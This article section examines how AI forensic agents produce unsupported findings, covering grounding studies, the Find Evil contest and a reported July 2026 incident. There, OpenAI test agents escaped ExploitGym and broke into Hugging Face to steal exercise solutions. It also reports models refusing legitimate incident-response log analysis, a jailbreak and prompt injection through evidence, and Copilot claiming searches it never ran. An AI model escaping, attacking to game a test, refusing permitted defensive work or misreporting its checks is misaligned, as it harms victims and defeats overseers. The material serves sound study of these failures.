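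### Naming the wrong person

One photograph in the Tow Center test showed Pope Leo XIV in May 2025. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican but named one of his predecessors, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI. This error led them to the wrong date and photographer as well. CJR suggests that the models may have named the earlier popes because there were more pictures of them online.

Millions of people could spot that mistake, and it did the pope no harm. But Peter Novak is a private person, and few strangers could tell that an agent had confused him with someone else. Though innocent, he might not learn of the accusation until his employer or the police had acted on it. Invented facts have already influenced official decisions. West Midlands Police, for example, relied on a football match that an AI tool had made up.

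Even at 90% precision, a list of 50 names would include about five wrong people. An investigator can reasonably use such a list for private enquiries, as long as someone checks each name before anyone publishes it, contacts an employer or makes an accusation.

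## Tying each finding to the record that supports it

Before anyone accuses Peter Novak, a reviewer needs to see which record connects him to the domain. An agent may name the right person without such a record, because it guessed or because the record it cites doesn't establish the connection. In an October 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked 28 questions that could not be answered from the evidence it had received. It gave definite answers to 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct.

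### True answers without support

An unsupported finding can still be true, as the claim that the hidden program stole Dana's password might be. Missing support hardly matters in ordinary question answering, where someone who asks when a bridge opened only needs the right year. An investigator has no known answer to check against, so the evidence is the only way to judge whether a finding is true. Traceability matters in courts and forensic standards because another examiner should be able to reach the same finding from the same records, and anyone accused should be able to challenge it. Guesses also tend to follow the usual pattern, so they go wrong in unusual cases, such as when an intruder has planted a false trail.

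*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) measured how often agents give the right answer without inspecting enough of the records that support it. The agents had to find the causes of faults in company databases. In one example, a daily revenue figure is $3 million too low because the exchange rates behind it are a day old. One agent opens the exchange rates and the payments that use them, and follows the error to the revenue figure. Another reads only the revenue figure and a log, then names the exchange rates. Both are right, but the second answer counts as unsupported because the agent inspected fewer than half of the records on the path from the cause to the wrong figure.

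Seven models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, and about 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, found the right cause in 68.8% of cases, and 14.8% of its correct answers were unsupported. All 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases with an explicit error, whose wording probably revealed the cause. The test accepts only one path per fault, so it may penalise an agent that established the cause in another way.

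A citation may not support the finding it is attached to, even if the software forces an agent to cite something for every finding. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked the citations in reports that agents had written from web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's links worked 99.2% of the time and led to a relevant page 89.8% of the time, but the page supported the claim only 58.7% of the time. That last figure may be too low because the researchers applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it.

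Model judges can also overlook missing support. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two judges gave scores of 0.85 or higher to an answer that depended on a record the agent had never retrieved.

### Saved actions from a simulated bank

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in a forensic setting, where the evidence was the saved log of an agent's actions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash and carried out customers' tasks at a simulated bank. Before each tool call, they had to write a short explanation and list the labels of the inputs they were relying on. The researchers obtained 64 usable cases from 96 saved runs, each built around one value that an agent had submitted, such as an account number.

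Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators. For each value, they had to determine whether it appeared in the customer's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited.

In one case, an agent opened a bill and sent money to the account number printed on it. The log lists the bill's text as "act-01.result" and the transfer as "act-02". The agent cited "in-3" as the basis for the transfer.

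The log alone doesn't show whether the label in-3 refers to the bill, the customer's request or some other input. A table linking labels to records settles the question, with one row that pairs in-3 with act-01.result. Yun and colleagues ran every case with and without the table, leaving the rest of the evidence unchanged. The table contains no text from the bill or the request, only links from labels to places in the log.

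The citation question has an exact answer. Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the set of labels the agent cited, and *m*(*b*) the record that the table gives for label *b*. The answer is

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*},

which means the records that both contain the value and appear among the agent's citations. In the example, *H* contains only the bill and *m*(in-3) is the bill, so *J* is the bill. Without the table, *m* is unknown. An investigator can then answer only if no earlier record contains the value or the agent cited nothing. That was true of 36 cases, which left 28 that needed the table.

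### One answer, scored with and without the table

Sonnet 4.6 answered that the agent had cited the bill, both with the table and without it. Yun and colleagues' scores treat the two identical answers differently:

| Score | What earns it | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the full record | Matching the complete saved run, including anything the model couldn't see | 1 | 1 |
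| Grounded correctness | Giving exactly the answer that the supplied evidence justifies | 0 | 1 |
| Justified abstention | Correctly answering that the evidence is insufficient | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported assertion | Going beyond the supplied evidence | 1 | 0 |

Without the table, a careful model would have abstained, scoring 1 for grounded correctness and 0 for agreement with the full record. A test that measured only agreement would therefore have scored the guess above the abstention.

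Even with the table, the finding shows only that the agent named the bill as its basis, not that the bill caused the transfer. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes among links that the system records during a run, links that the agent declares, and links that a person or model infers afterwards. A report should state which kind it relies on, because an agent can be wrong about its own reasons.

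### Guesses, and the effect of the table

In the 28 cases that needed the table, the models answered the citation question as follows:

| Model and evidence | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
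| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet's guesses were usually right because the agents usually behaved as one would expect. In 24 of the 28 cases, the agent had cited a record containing the value. In the other four, an investigator who assumed it had would report a citation the agent never made. Some of these runs came from an experiment where an attacker planted instructions in documents, so a wrong guess could lead an investigator to suspect a harmless document.

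Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so poor searching doesn't explain the guesses. Both models could also abstain. In a companion test that gave them only the tool log, without the agent's explanation or labels, they correctly declined to answer the citation question every time. They started guessing when they could see a label but not what it referred to.

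Yun and colleagues replaced labels like "in-3" with random strings to test whether the labels' wording encouraged this. Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, while Sonnet's stayed at 26. Each model answered only once per condition, so part of Luna's change may be due to chance.

Supplying the table raised the number of grounded answers across all 64 cases from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. The number of answers that agreed with the full record rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna, because the table often supported an answer that the model had already guessed.

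Each model still got 15 of the 64 cases wrong when given the table. Eleven of Sonnet's 15 errors were on cases that didn't need the table. The most common mistakes were naming a record that didn't belong in the answer and abstaining when the evidence was sufficient.

An ordinary matching program made no errors, with or without the table. It searches the earlier records for the exact value, looks up the cited labels and reports the overlap. If it needs the table and doesn't have it, it abstains. Its perfect score is expected, because it follows the same rules that define the right answer, but it still means a team has no reason to give this step to a model. The program only finds exact matches, so it would miss an account number typed with spaces, and it can't judge whether the meaning of a document supports a claim.

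The 64 cases cover only 13 tasks at one simulated bank, and both models worked with extended reasoning turned off. Higher reasoning settings or newer models might lead to less guessing. The researchers removed the table on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack one. Still, the results give teams a good reason to export the table with the log, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

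### When a model should decline to answer

A model needs to decline in the right cases, so telling it to decline more often isn't enough. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate of declining by only about 5 percentage points on average. How often a model declines therefore seems to depend more on its general habits than on whether the choices include the correct answer.

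A model may also detect that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer, as *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes. A reviewer may find doubts in the model's reasoning that are missing from its report.

A definite finding that something didn't happen also needs support. Flynt gives the example of an agent that searches only the ticket system and reports that no review of an incident exists, although the team may have filed one elsewhere. In Dana's case, the finding that "no other accounts were affected" would need a list of the accounts and logs the agent checked.

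### Agreement between models

Asking a second model may not catch a guess, because both models can guess the same answer without evidence. In the bank study, Luna made 12 true but unsupported guesses without the table, and Sonnet made the same guess in 11 of those cases. Neither model had seen a record that established the answer, so comparing their answers would not have exposed those 11 guesses.

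Models also make the same mistakes, as Grok and ChatGPT did in Full Fact's tests, so their agreement is weak evidence of truth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to deciding whether a record supports a finding. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

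*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

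*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of false claims would get past both. That share would be 2.9% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 2.2% if the correlation were 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Getting a second opinion from a different company's model is therefore not much of a safeguard.

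Asking the same model repeatedly is also an unreliable way to check a finding. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined difficult science questions on which GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

These studies used older or open models, and the exact rates will differ for current ones. But better models may not remove the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Disagreement is still useful because it shows a reviewer where to look first.

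### Labelling every row of a phone's databases

To avoid losing the link between a finding and its record, a team can label each record before the model reads anything. In a February 2026 case study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu gave every database row on a phone a permanent label. The label starts with eight characters of a digest computed from the device, file path and database name, followed by the table name and row number. Row 42 of a WhatsApp message table, for example, became "788492af_messages_42". Each item the model extracted kept its row's label, so a reviewer could return to the original.

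The phone came from training competitions about a fictional car-theft ring, for which the correct answers were known. GPT-4 extracted names, addresses, times and searches from 2,000 rows of the phone's data and gave each item a confidence score. The researchers then merged items from the same row and linked related items in a graph.

| Output | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted items | 40 of 42 | 95.2% |
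| Merged records | 24 of 26 | 92.3% |
| Links between items | 68 of 72 | 94.4% |

Every item kept its label, including those in the four wrong links. In one, the system linked an email address to Twitter, though no log supported this. A reviewer who followed the label would have found a real row containing the address, but that row didn't establish the link. There may be more than four wrong links, since the paper counts as valid another statement that the user interacted with the same address's content on Twitter.

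Another example shows why a reviewer should open the original row. The paper prints the row with the address "heisenbergercarro@gmail.com", but the model's cleaned-up version is "heisenbergcarro@gmail.com", with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. If the model dropped two letters, it named a different account. However, the paper may have misprinted the row, because the byte just before the address has the value 25, which is the length of the shorter version, and many file formats store a text's length in that position. A reviewer would need the original database to tell which address is correct, since the model's confidence score can't settle it.

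Khatiwala and colleagues also report 100% recall, but they calculated it by assuming that the model had missed nothing. They tested the model on only every sixth row, so the results don't show what a full search would find or miss. With only 42 extracted items, the true precision could plausibly be from about 84% to 99%. The study covers one phone and an old model. The researchers found the wrong links by checking them against the competition's answers, which investigators don't have in a live case.

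In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that tracing items of evidence to their source is not enough, because a report can still draw unsupported conclusions from them. They had three models write reports on two phones, then split the reports into 612 claims and checked each one. For the first phone, every model included all 27 facts that the report needed, but the models differed in how many of the required citations were valid. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 168 valid citations out of 189 required, compared with 145 of 189 for a large Qwen3 model and none of 135 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

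The researchers had decided in advance that the second phone contained nothing reportable, so a good report would have said only that. The three models instead made 38 unsupported claims, often by reading too much into technical records. For example, a file's presence on a phone doesn't prove who put it there.

Checking claims at this level of detail is difficult for people too. Three doctoral researchers with forensic training labelled the 612 claims, and their first and second assessments agreed on only 494.

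## Checks built into the software around the model

Checking every claim in a report by hand is slow, so developers have built some of the checks into the software around the model. They give the agent read-only access to the evidence, use ordinary programs to extract facts before the model sees them, require every finding to cite a logged tool call, and add a second pass to try to refute the first one's findings.

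These safeguards work well against some errors. In a May 2026 test, replacing a model's review of its own work with a rule-based check raised precision from 65% to 91%. The harness that won a large 2026 contest rejects any finding not backed by a real tool call, but it still produced claims that contradicted the answer key. Most of the safeguards also do little about evidence the agent never looked for.

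### Protocol SIFT and the Find Evil contest

The SANS Institute maintains the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of more than 200 forensic programs. The institute's experimental Protocol SIFT connects them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An investigator types a request in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the programs, runs them and interprets the output.

In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, gives the example of an agent asked to find hidden programs in a memory dump. The agent runs one tool that reads the operating system's list of running programs and another that scans the whole memory dump for programs. A program that only the second tool finds may be hidden, although one that has already closed can look the same. The agent then checks whether the program had any network connections.

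In this design, the forensic programs produce all the evidence, and the harness logs the model version, the prompt, the program and its raw output. Lee acknowledges that the model can still overstate what the output shows, and that it sometimes guesses when a file format is unfamiliar. When SANS Institute (2026) launched the Find Evil contest that April, it admitted that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than the team would like".

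The contest asked developers to improve Protocol SIFT within two months. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports that 291 teams submitted working code and 123 entries qualified for judging. Ninety practising incident responders then completed 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per entry.

### The fourteen-minute demonstration

Lee had introduced Protocol SIFT on stage at the RSAC security conference in March 2026, where it analysed a compromised computer in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. SANS's accounts differ on how long a person would have taken. SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* gives one working day, SANS Institute's *RSAC 2026* (2026) gives about three days, and the contest announcements give a week or longer. With eight-hour days and a five-day week, these estimates make the agent about 33, 100 or 166 times faster. None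 of the accounts describes a timed test of a person working on the same computer.

Conference Intel's *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation* (2026), a brief summary of a talk Lee gave at another conference, reports the same time to the second, so the figure probably comes from a single run. It also gives the agent's accuracy as 100% on a computer that Lee had compromised himself. The result was easy to score because Lee knew the answer, but a presenter who sets up the target may also choose, even unintentionally, an attack that suits the tools.

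The 14 minutes also exclude the time needed to check the results. SANS Institute says a trained investigator must always validate and interpret them, so a fair comparison would add that time to the agent's.

### Read-only access

An agent with an ordinary command line can delete a file as easily as it can read one. Telling it not to change anything is weak protection, because the model may ignore the instruction. A stronger method is to block all writing to the evidence and replace the command line with a fixed set of functions, such as one that lists the programs a Windows computer has run. The agent then has no way to issue a destructive command. *The Speed Problem*, a copy of the contest's entry page, calls this the soundest of the four designs it suggests and the one that takes the most work.

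Mulder, the winning entry, has 145 such functions and no command line. The judges tried to make the 123 entries alter the evidence, and almost all the entries blocked the attempts. Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, refused all 14 attempts, and the evidence's hash was unchanged afterwards. Protections written in code can still have bugs. FindEvil, which came fourth, had two flaws in its protections, which its developers found and fixed.

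A fixed set of functions also limits what the agent can examine. If none of them decodes an unusual file, the agent can't write a script to do it. Camel, the third-placed entry, lets the model write scripts, but they run in an isolated area and can call only approved forensic functions.

Read-only access keeps the evidence intact, but an agent can still misread it. Text planted in the evidence can also mislead an agent, so *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) recommends treating the agent's output as a hypothesis to verify.

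### Extracting facts before the model reads them

A parser is a program that uses fixed rules to extract items such as addresses or times from a file. It copies each item exactly, whereas a model reading thousands of lines may not. In *find-evil*, contest entrant vinayvobbili describes models that changed the ending of a web address from .ru to .com or altered the last digits of a network address. Either mistake could lead a firm to block an innocent site and leave the intruder's open.

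The entry, also called find-evil, sends the raw output of the forensic programs to a parser and has the agent compare its reading with the parser's result. On one computer, the agent saw connections only to internal machines and concluded that the intruder had no outside server. One of those machines was a proxy, which passes traffic on to the internet, so the outside address never appeared in the list of connections. The parser found the address in a command the intruder had run, and the agent withdrew its conclusion.

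A parser can't identify which items matter. The same computer held 15 suspicious outside domains. Fourteen came from junk email, and the agent had to work out that only one belonged to the intrusion. A parser also misses any item in a form its rules don't cover.

The benefit disappears if the model rewrites the values afterwards. In the phone study by Khatiwala and colleagues, the model had instructions to correct inconsistencies and reconstruct missing values, which may explain the email address that lost two letters. It would be safer to copy the parser's value straight into the report and keep the model's version as a comment.

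These examples come from the developer, who hasn't yet measured how often the agent makes mistakes with and without the parser. The case for parsers is still strong, because ordinary software can copy data exactly and reliably with little computing power.

### Requiring a tool call for every finding

Mulder works in five phases. It lists the evidence, runs forensic programs on each machine, links events across machines, challenges its own account and writes the report. Each tool call gets an identifier in a log that the agent can add to but not edit. Every finding must cite at least one identifier, and the harness rejects any finding that cites a call not in the log.

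This rule stops an agent from citing a check it never ran, as Copilot did when it claimed to have run three reverse image searches. It doesn't test whether the output supports the finding. If an agent reports that Dana's laptop contacted the intruder's server at 203.0.113.17, and cites a real tool call whose output lists 203.0.113.71, the finding passes because the call exists.

*witness*, a tool by the developer of find-evil, adds a rule-based check that the cited output contains what the finding claims. This check would catch the swapped digits. But Yun and colleagues found that even a correct answer can lack support. Even with the right address, the output would show only that the laptop connected to it, and the agent would need other evidence that the server belonged to the intruder.

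Mulder's own results show how much error remains after its citation check. The developer ran it on a public practice case about stolen company data, for which NIST provides an answer key with 20 items. The documentation for *mulder*, from November 2026, gives the median of three runs per model:

| Model | Exact fact stated | At least related evidence found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
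| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The false positives are claims that contradict the answer key, and all of them had passed the citation check. The larger problem, shown in the first two columns, is that Opus 4.6 found evidence related to nearly every item but gave the exact serial number, filename, time or count for fewer than half. That is good enough for a lead to follow up, but not for a finished report.

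The harness also didn't make up for weaker models. With the same tools and rules, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B stated at most 5% of the facts exactly. The case and its answers are public, so the scores could be lower on new evidence.

Mulder also checks the work between phases, but mostly by counting. It may require the agent to examine a minimum number of sources or check that the agent has submitted findings. These rules prevent an agent from stopping almost immediately, but they might also push it to report something on a computer where nothing happened.

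### A second pass that tries to refute the first

In Mulder's fourth phase, the agent proposes other explanations for the evidence and searches for facts that contradict its main account. It also lists suitable programs it never ran and sources it never cited. This list is especially useful because it can reveal missing work, which checking existing findings for errors cannot do.

TRUDI, the runner-up, links its findings in chains of cause and effect and runs them through more than 15 checks in code. The judges' comments describe an eight-machine investigation that began with a briefing containing planted clues. At its 54th tool call, the agent searched for the clues, found nothing and rejected the briefing. This habit is valuable because investigators often start with a mistaken theory. But as in alert triage, an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

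Protocol SIFT++ divides the work between an investigator and a "Skeptic", which reruns the forensic programs to try to disprove each finding. In one case, the agent had confirmed that a computer contained a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's activity from the operating system. When a judge had it reproduce the analysis independently, it withdrew the finding as a "symbol artifact". Memory tools use symbol tables to locate an operating system's data, and a wrong or incomplete table can make normal memory look altered, which is presumably what happened here.

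The Skeptic has an advantage because it gets new output instead of rereading the old. *Refute-or-Promote*, an April 2026 study of agents that look for software flaws, supports this approach. It reports that reviewing models caught faulty reasoning but not factual errors, which only a practical test exposed. In three documented cases, the reviewers all agreed on a wrong finding. Rerunning a program can also miss errors, because a program with a faulty table will make the same mistake each time.

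A reviewer that only removes findings can raise precision but not recall. The reviewers in *Refute-or-Promote* had instructions to reject findings where they could, and they unanimously rejected a real flaw in an image-colour library before a person overruled them. The study didn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many other real flaws they rejected.

The wording of the reviewer's instructions can reduce this risk. Tsegai and colleagues told their reviewing agent not to disagree by default. If the first agent proposed closing an alert, the reviewer had to check whether that agent had found a harmless explanation or had merely failed to find anything suspicious.

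### What the Find Evil judges could measure

In its August 2026 announcement, SANS Institute described fabrication as "effectively ruled out" among the entries. Just before that, it said that almost every entry blocked attempts to alter the evidence. Blocking alteration does not rule out fabrication, because an agent can leave a disk untouched and still describe it wrongly.

According to the SANS Institute, nearly every serious entry required its findings to be traceable to real evidence. If the code enforces this properly, an agent can't cite a file or tool call that doesn't exist, but its findings can still be false. Protocol SIFT++ had confirmed a rootkit that didn't exist, another finalist withdrew four of its own false positives, and Mulder still made false claims on the NIST case.

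Judges scored each entry on six criteria: how well it worked unaided, accuracy, breadth and depth, protections, the audit trail, and ease of use. SANS counts more than 10,000 scores, which is consistent with 1,775 evaluations of six scores each. The evaluations were therefore probably score sheets, so the total doesn't show that judges tested the entries on 1,775 cases with known answers.

The judging was still much more demanding than a review of demonstration videos. The judges ran the entries on real case data, attacked their protections, traced findings back to the original records, and reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen. SANS created Protocol SIFT and had an interest in the contest's success, but SANS Institute's *The Deep Dive* describes Lee asking sceptics to become judges.

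Tracing a reported finding measures precision, but none of the six criteria measured recall. The accuracy criterion covered whether findings were correct, and the breadth criterion covered how much data an agent could handle. Teams had to list missed artefacts in an accuracy report, but they wrote that report themselves and couldn't list artefacts that neither they nor their agent had noticed.

A few figures do bear on completeness:

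| Entry | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mulder | 119 of 143 artefacts found (83%) | One judge's run on one disk image |
| FindEvil | 98.6% recall on 552 attacks | Apparently the team's own test set |
| Protocol SIFT++ | 100% precision and recall | One case with a public answer key |

The Mulder result is the most informative because a judge ran the test. But in the published comment, the judge didn't say how many false findings came with the 119, or whether the 24 missed artefacts included a persistence mechanism.

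Heather Barnhart, a SANS forensic examiner and one of the judges, had raised this problem at RSAC. She worked on the Idaho murders investigation and argued that an AI left to run it would have cleared Bryan Kohberger, because he had wiped his digital traces. This is her prediction, not a test result, but checks on reported findings would not have helped in such a case, because the clue was the absence of records a person would normally leave.

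### HunterAgent: a model proposes and rules decide

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cases where an intruder has deleted part of the logs. The system starts with an alert and a later event, and has to find the steps that connect them.

The model proposes a next step, such as a command window starting a script, using patterns from known attacks. Fixed rules first discard impossible proposals, such as a connection to a port number that can't exist. A rule-based verifier then searches the surviving logs for a matching record. For a network connection, both addresses, both ports and the protocol must match, and the times must be close. For a program, the verifier also checks which program started it. The model can't supply any of these identifying details.

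If the verifier finds a match, it accepts the step. If it finds none, the system can keep the step as a lead, but the step adds to the cost of the whole path. The cost is higher if the step is unlike any known attack or if the time gap is unusual. The system keeps a path with total cost *C* and *L* unverified steps only if

*C* ≤ *B*(1 + 0.25*L*).

The team removed single records from harmless activity, had the system fill the gaps, and set *B* so that the cost stayed at or below it in 99% of these reconstructions. In the main test *B* was 3.7, so a path with two unverified steps could cost up to 5.55. When no path stays within the limit, the system reports that the evidence is insufficient. Its reports list verified steps separately from leads, so an analyst can see what still needs proof.

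The main test used 40 staged attacks on a network of 28 machines, with 30% of the logs suppressed. All three systems below ran on GPT-4o:

| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with the same search tools | 46.2% | 78.4% | $0.62 |
| HunterAgent, with the model reviewing its own steps | 64.8% | 76.1% | Not reported |
| HunterAgent, with the rule-based verifier | 91.3% | 82.7% | $0.19 |

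The second and third rows differ only in what checks the steps, so the 26.5-point rise in precision is good evidence that the verifier helps. The plain agent could run the same searches, but it decided when to run them. HunterAgent cost less because it searched by rule and called the model only about five times per investigation.

Rules alone were not enough. SLEUTH, an older program that follows recorded links between events, had 99.1% precision but only 18.5% recall, because it couldn't follow those links where records were missing.

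Zhao and colleagues also ran HunterAgent with weaker models on the OpTC logs. With Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4o, precision fell from 90.4% to 85.0% and recall from 81.5% to 72.0%. The verifier applies the same rules whichever model makes a proposal, so it rejects many of a weak model's wrong steps. Some wrong steps remain, either as unverified leads or because a surviving record matches the proposal by coincidence. The verifier also can't propose steps, so any step the model misses stays missing.

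The same pattern appeared as the researchers removed more logs. With 70% missing, recall fell to 27.3% while precision was still 84.0%, and the system reported insufficient evidence in 95.7% of investigations. That is much better than an invented account, though it leaves most of the work to a person. The verifier also relies on the surviving records being genuine. When the researchers added forged network records, precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%.

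All of these models date from 2024. A current model would probably make better proposals, but it would also improve a plain agent, so the verifier's advantage may now be smaller. The task was also easier than most investigations in that HunterAgent started with both ends of the path. In Dana's case, the firm would have the 02:14 alert but would still have to find out that the trail led to the director's mailbox.

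## What practitioners report from live incidents

Researchers can score an agent on a staged attack because they already know what happened. Investigators of a live incident have no known answer to check against, so their own account may be the main evidence of how well their agents worked. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published an unusually detailed account after a break-in in July 2026.

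Hugging Face's agents helped reconstruct about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, and the company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Other parties have since confirmed the general account of the incident. But Hugging Face had only part of the attacker's logs, so it can't know how many actions it missed.

### The break-in

The attacker was also a system of agents. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They then took over a code-testing service on another company's machines and used it as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as explaining that the agents inferred Hugging Face might store the solutions to the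 exercises and broke in to steal them.

The first recovered action dates from 02:28 UTC on Thursday, July 9. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off their access on Monday, July 13. The agents got in through the software that processes user-uploaded datasets.

### Detected, but not escalated

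Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the signals from its security software. The company's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, credits this system with discovering the attack by linking those signals.

The technical timeline that followed on July 27 was less flattering. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a software company's summary of the incident, reports that the system linked the signals but misjudged how serious they were, so it didn't call the staff on duty, which delayed the response. By contrast, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* states that nothing linked the signals during the attack. ZenML's version is more likely, since it fits the July 16 disclosure and techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives the same account. All three agree that the alert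 didn't get the priority it needed.

The agents had done much of their work over a weekend. As one of its fixes, Hugging Face improved its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

ZenML doesn't say how long the delay lasted, but a few hours could have mattered. According to noze, the agents took less than three hours that Saturday to go from full control of one machine to administrator rights over several groups of servers. They had control of the machine at 19:53 UTC, connected it to the company's private network at 21:23, and gained the administrator rights with a stolen credential at 22:43.

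Lowering the alert threshold can catch attacks that a model has rated too low, but it also raises more false alarms, as the AuditBench triage test showed. A company can avoid some of this trade-off by using fixed rules for the most dangerous events. According to ZenML, Hugging Face has since added critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour and a tool that flags access tokens used from unexpected places.

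Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that the critical measure is "time to conviction", presumably the time defenders take to become sure an attack is under way. Recorded Future sells security services, but the argument is sound, because a test that scores only the final verdict would give Hugging Face's system the same mark whether it alerted someone on Saturday or on Monday.

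### Commercial models that refused the work

Once the team knew about the attack, it sent the logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The two are hard to tell apart because a command that steals a password looks the same whether an intruder is writing it or an investigator is asking what it does.

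Hugging Face didn't name the models at first, and Fortune (2026) reported only that an American company had made the one it tried. Both noze and ZenML, drawing on the July 27 timeline, identify the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include the number of requests it sent or the share that safeguards blocked, so the refusal rate is unknown. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused to examine one of the ten hacked servers in Wang and colleagues' test, and Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak to test GPT-5.

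A partial refusal could be harder to notice than a complete one. If a model declined to process only the most malicious records, the timeline would be missing important events. A harness can guard against this by listing every record that the model didn't process.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The team ran a compressed version on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Its disclosure doesn't compare GLM 5.2 with the blocked models, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Any loss may have been small, since the earlier GLM-5.1 came close to Claude Opus 4.7 on detection in Wang and colleagues' test.

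*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, gives Hugging Face's advice to prepare a self-hosted model before an incident. The company distributes such models and benefits if others follow the advice. Still, a security team can easily test beforehand whether its usual model will read attack logs, which is better than finding out during an attack that it won't.

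### How the agents rebuilt the attack

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from a code-testing service the agents had taken over. It matched the log entries to commands and compared them with its own systems' logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, an average of fewer than three actions per cluster.

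The investigating agents put the actions in order, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, extracted addresses and other signs of the intrusion, and separated real damage from decoys. GLM 5.2 also helped build a tool for browsing the records, so people could look up the entries themselves.

The hardest part was probably distinguishing what was attempted from what actually happened. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, told the magazine that every destructive cloud command included the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the system only simulate the action. An investigating agent that noticed the delete command but overlooked the setting would report a deletion that never happened.

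A summary can also easily understate what an attacker achieved. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the attacker still opened one object containing 136 keys. Saying that the controls blocked the attempts would be accurate for nearly all of them but would miss the most important one.

The attacker's log can also be false, because a model may record that it copied a database when the copy failed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI attacker. One of its authors, writing for the SANS Institute, warns investigators about reconstructing "a possibly hallucinated attack path".

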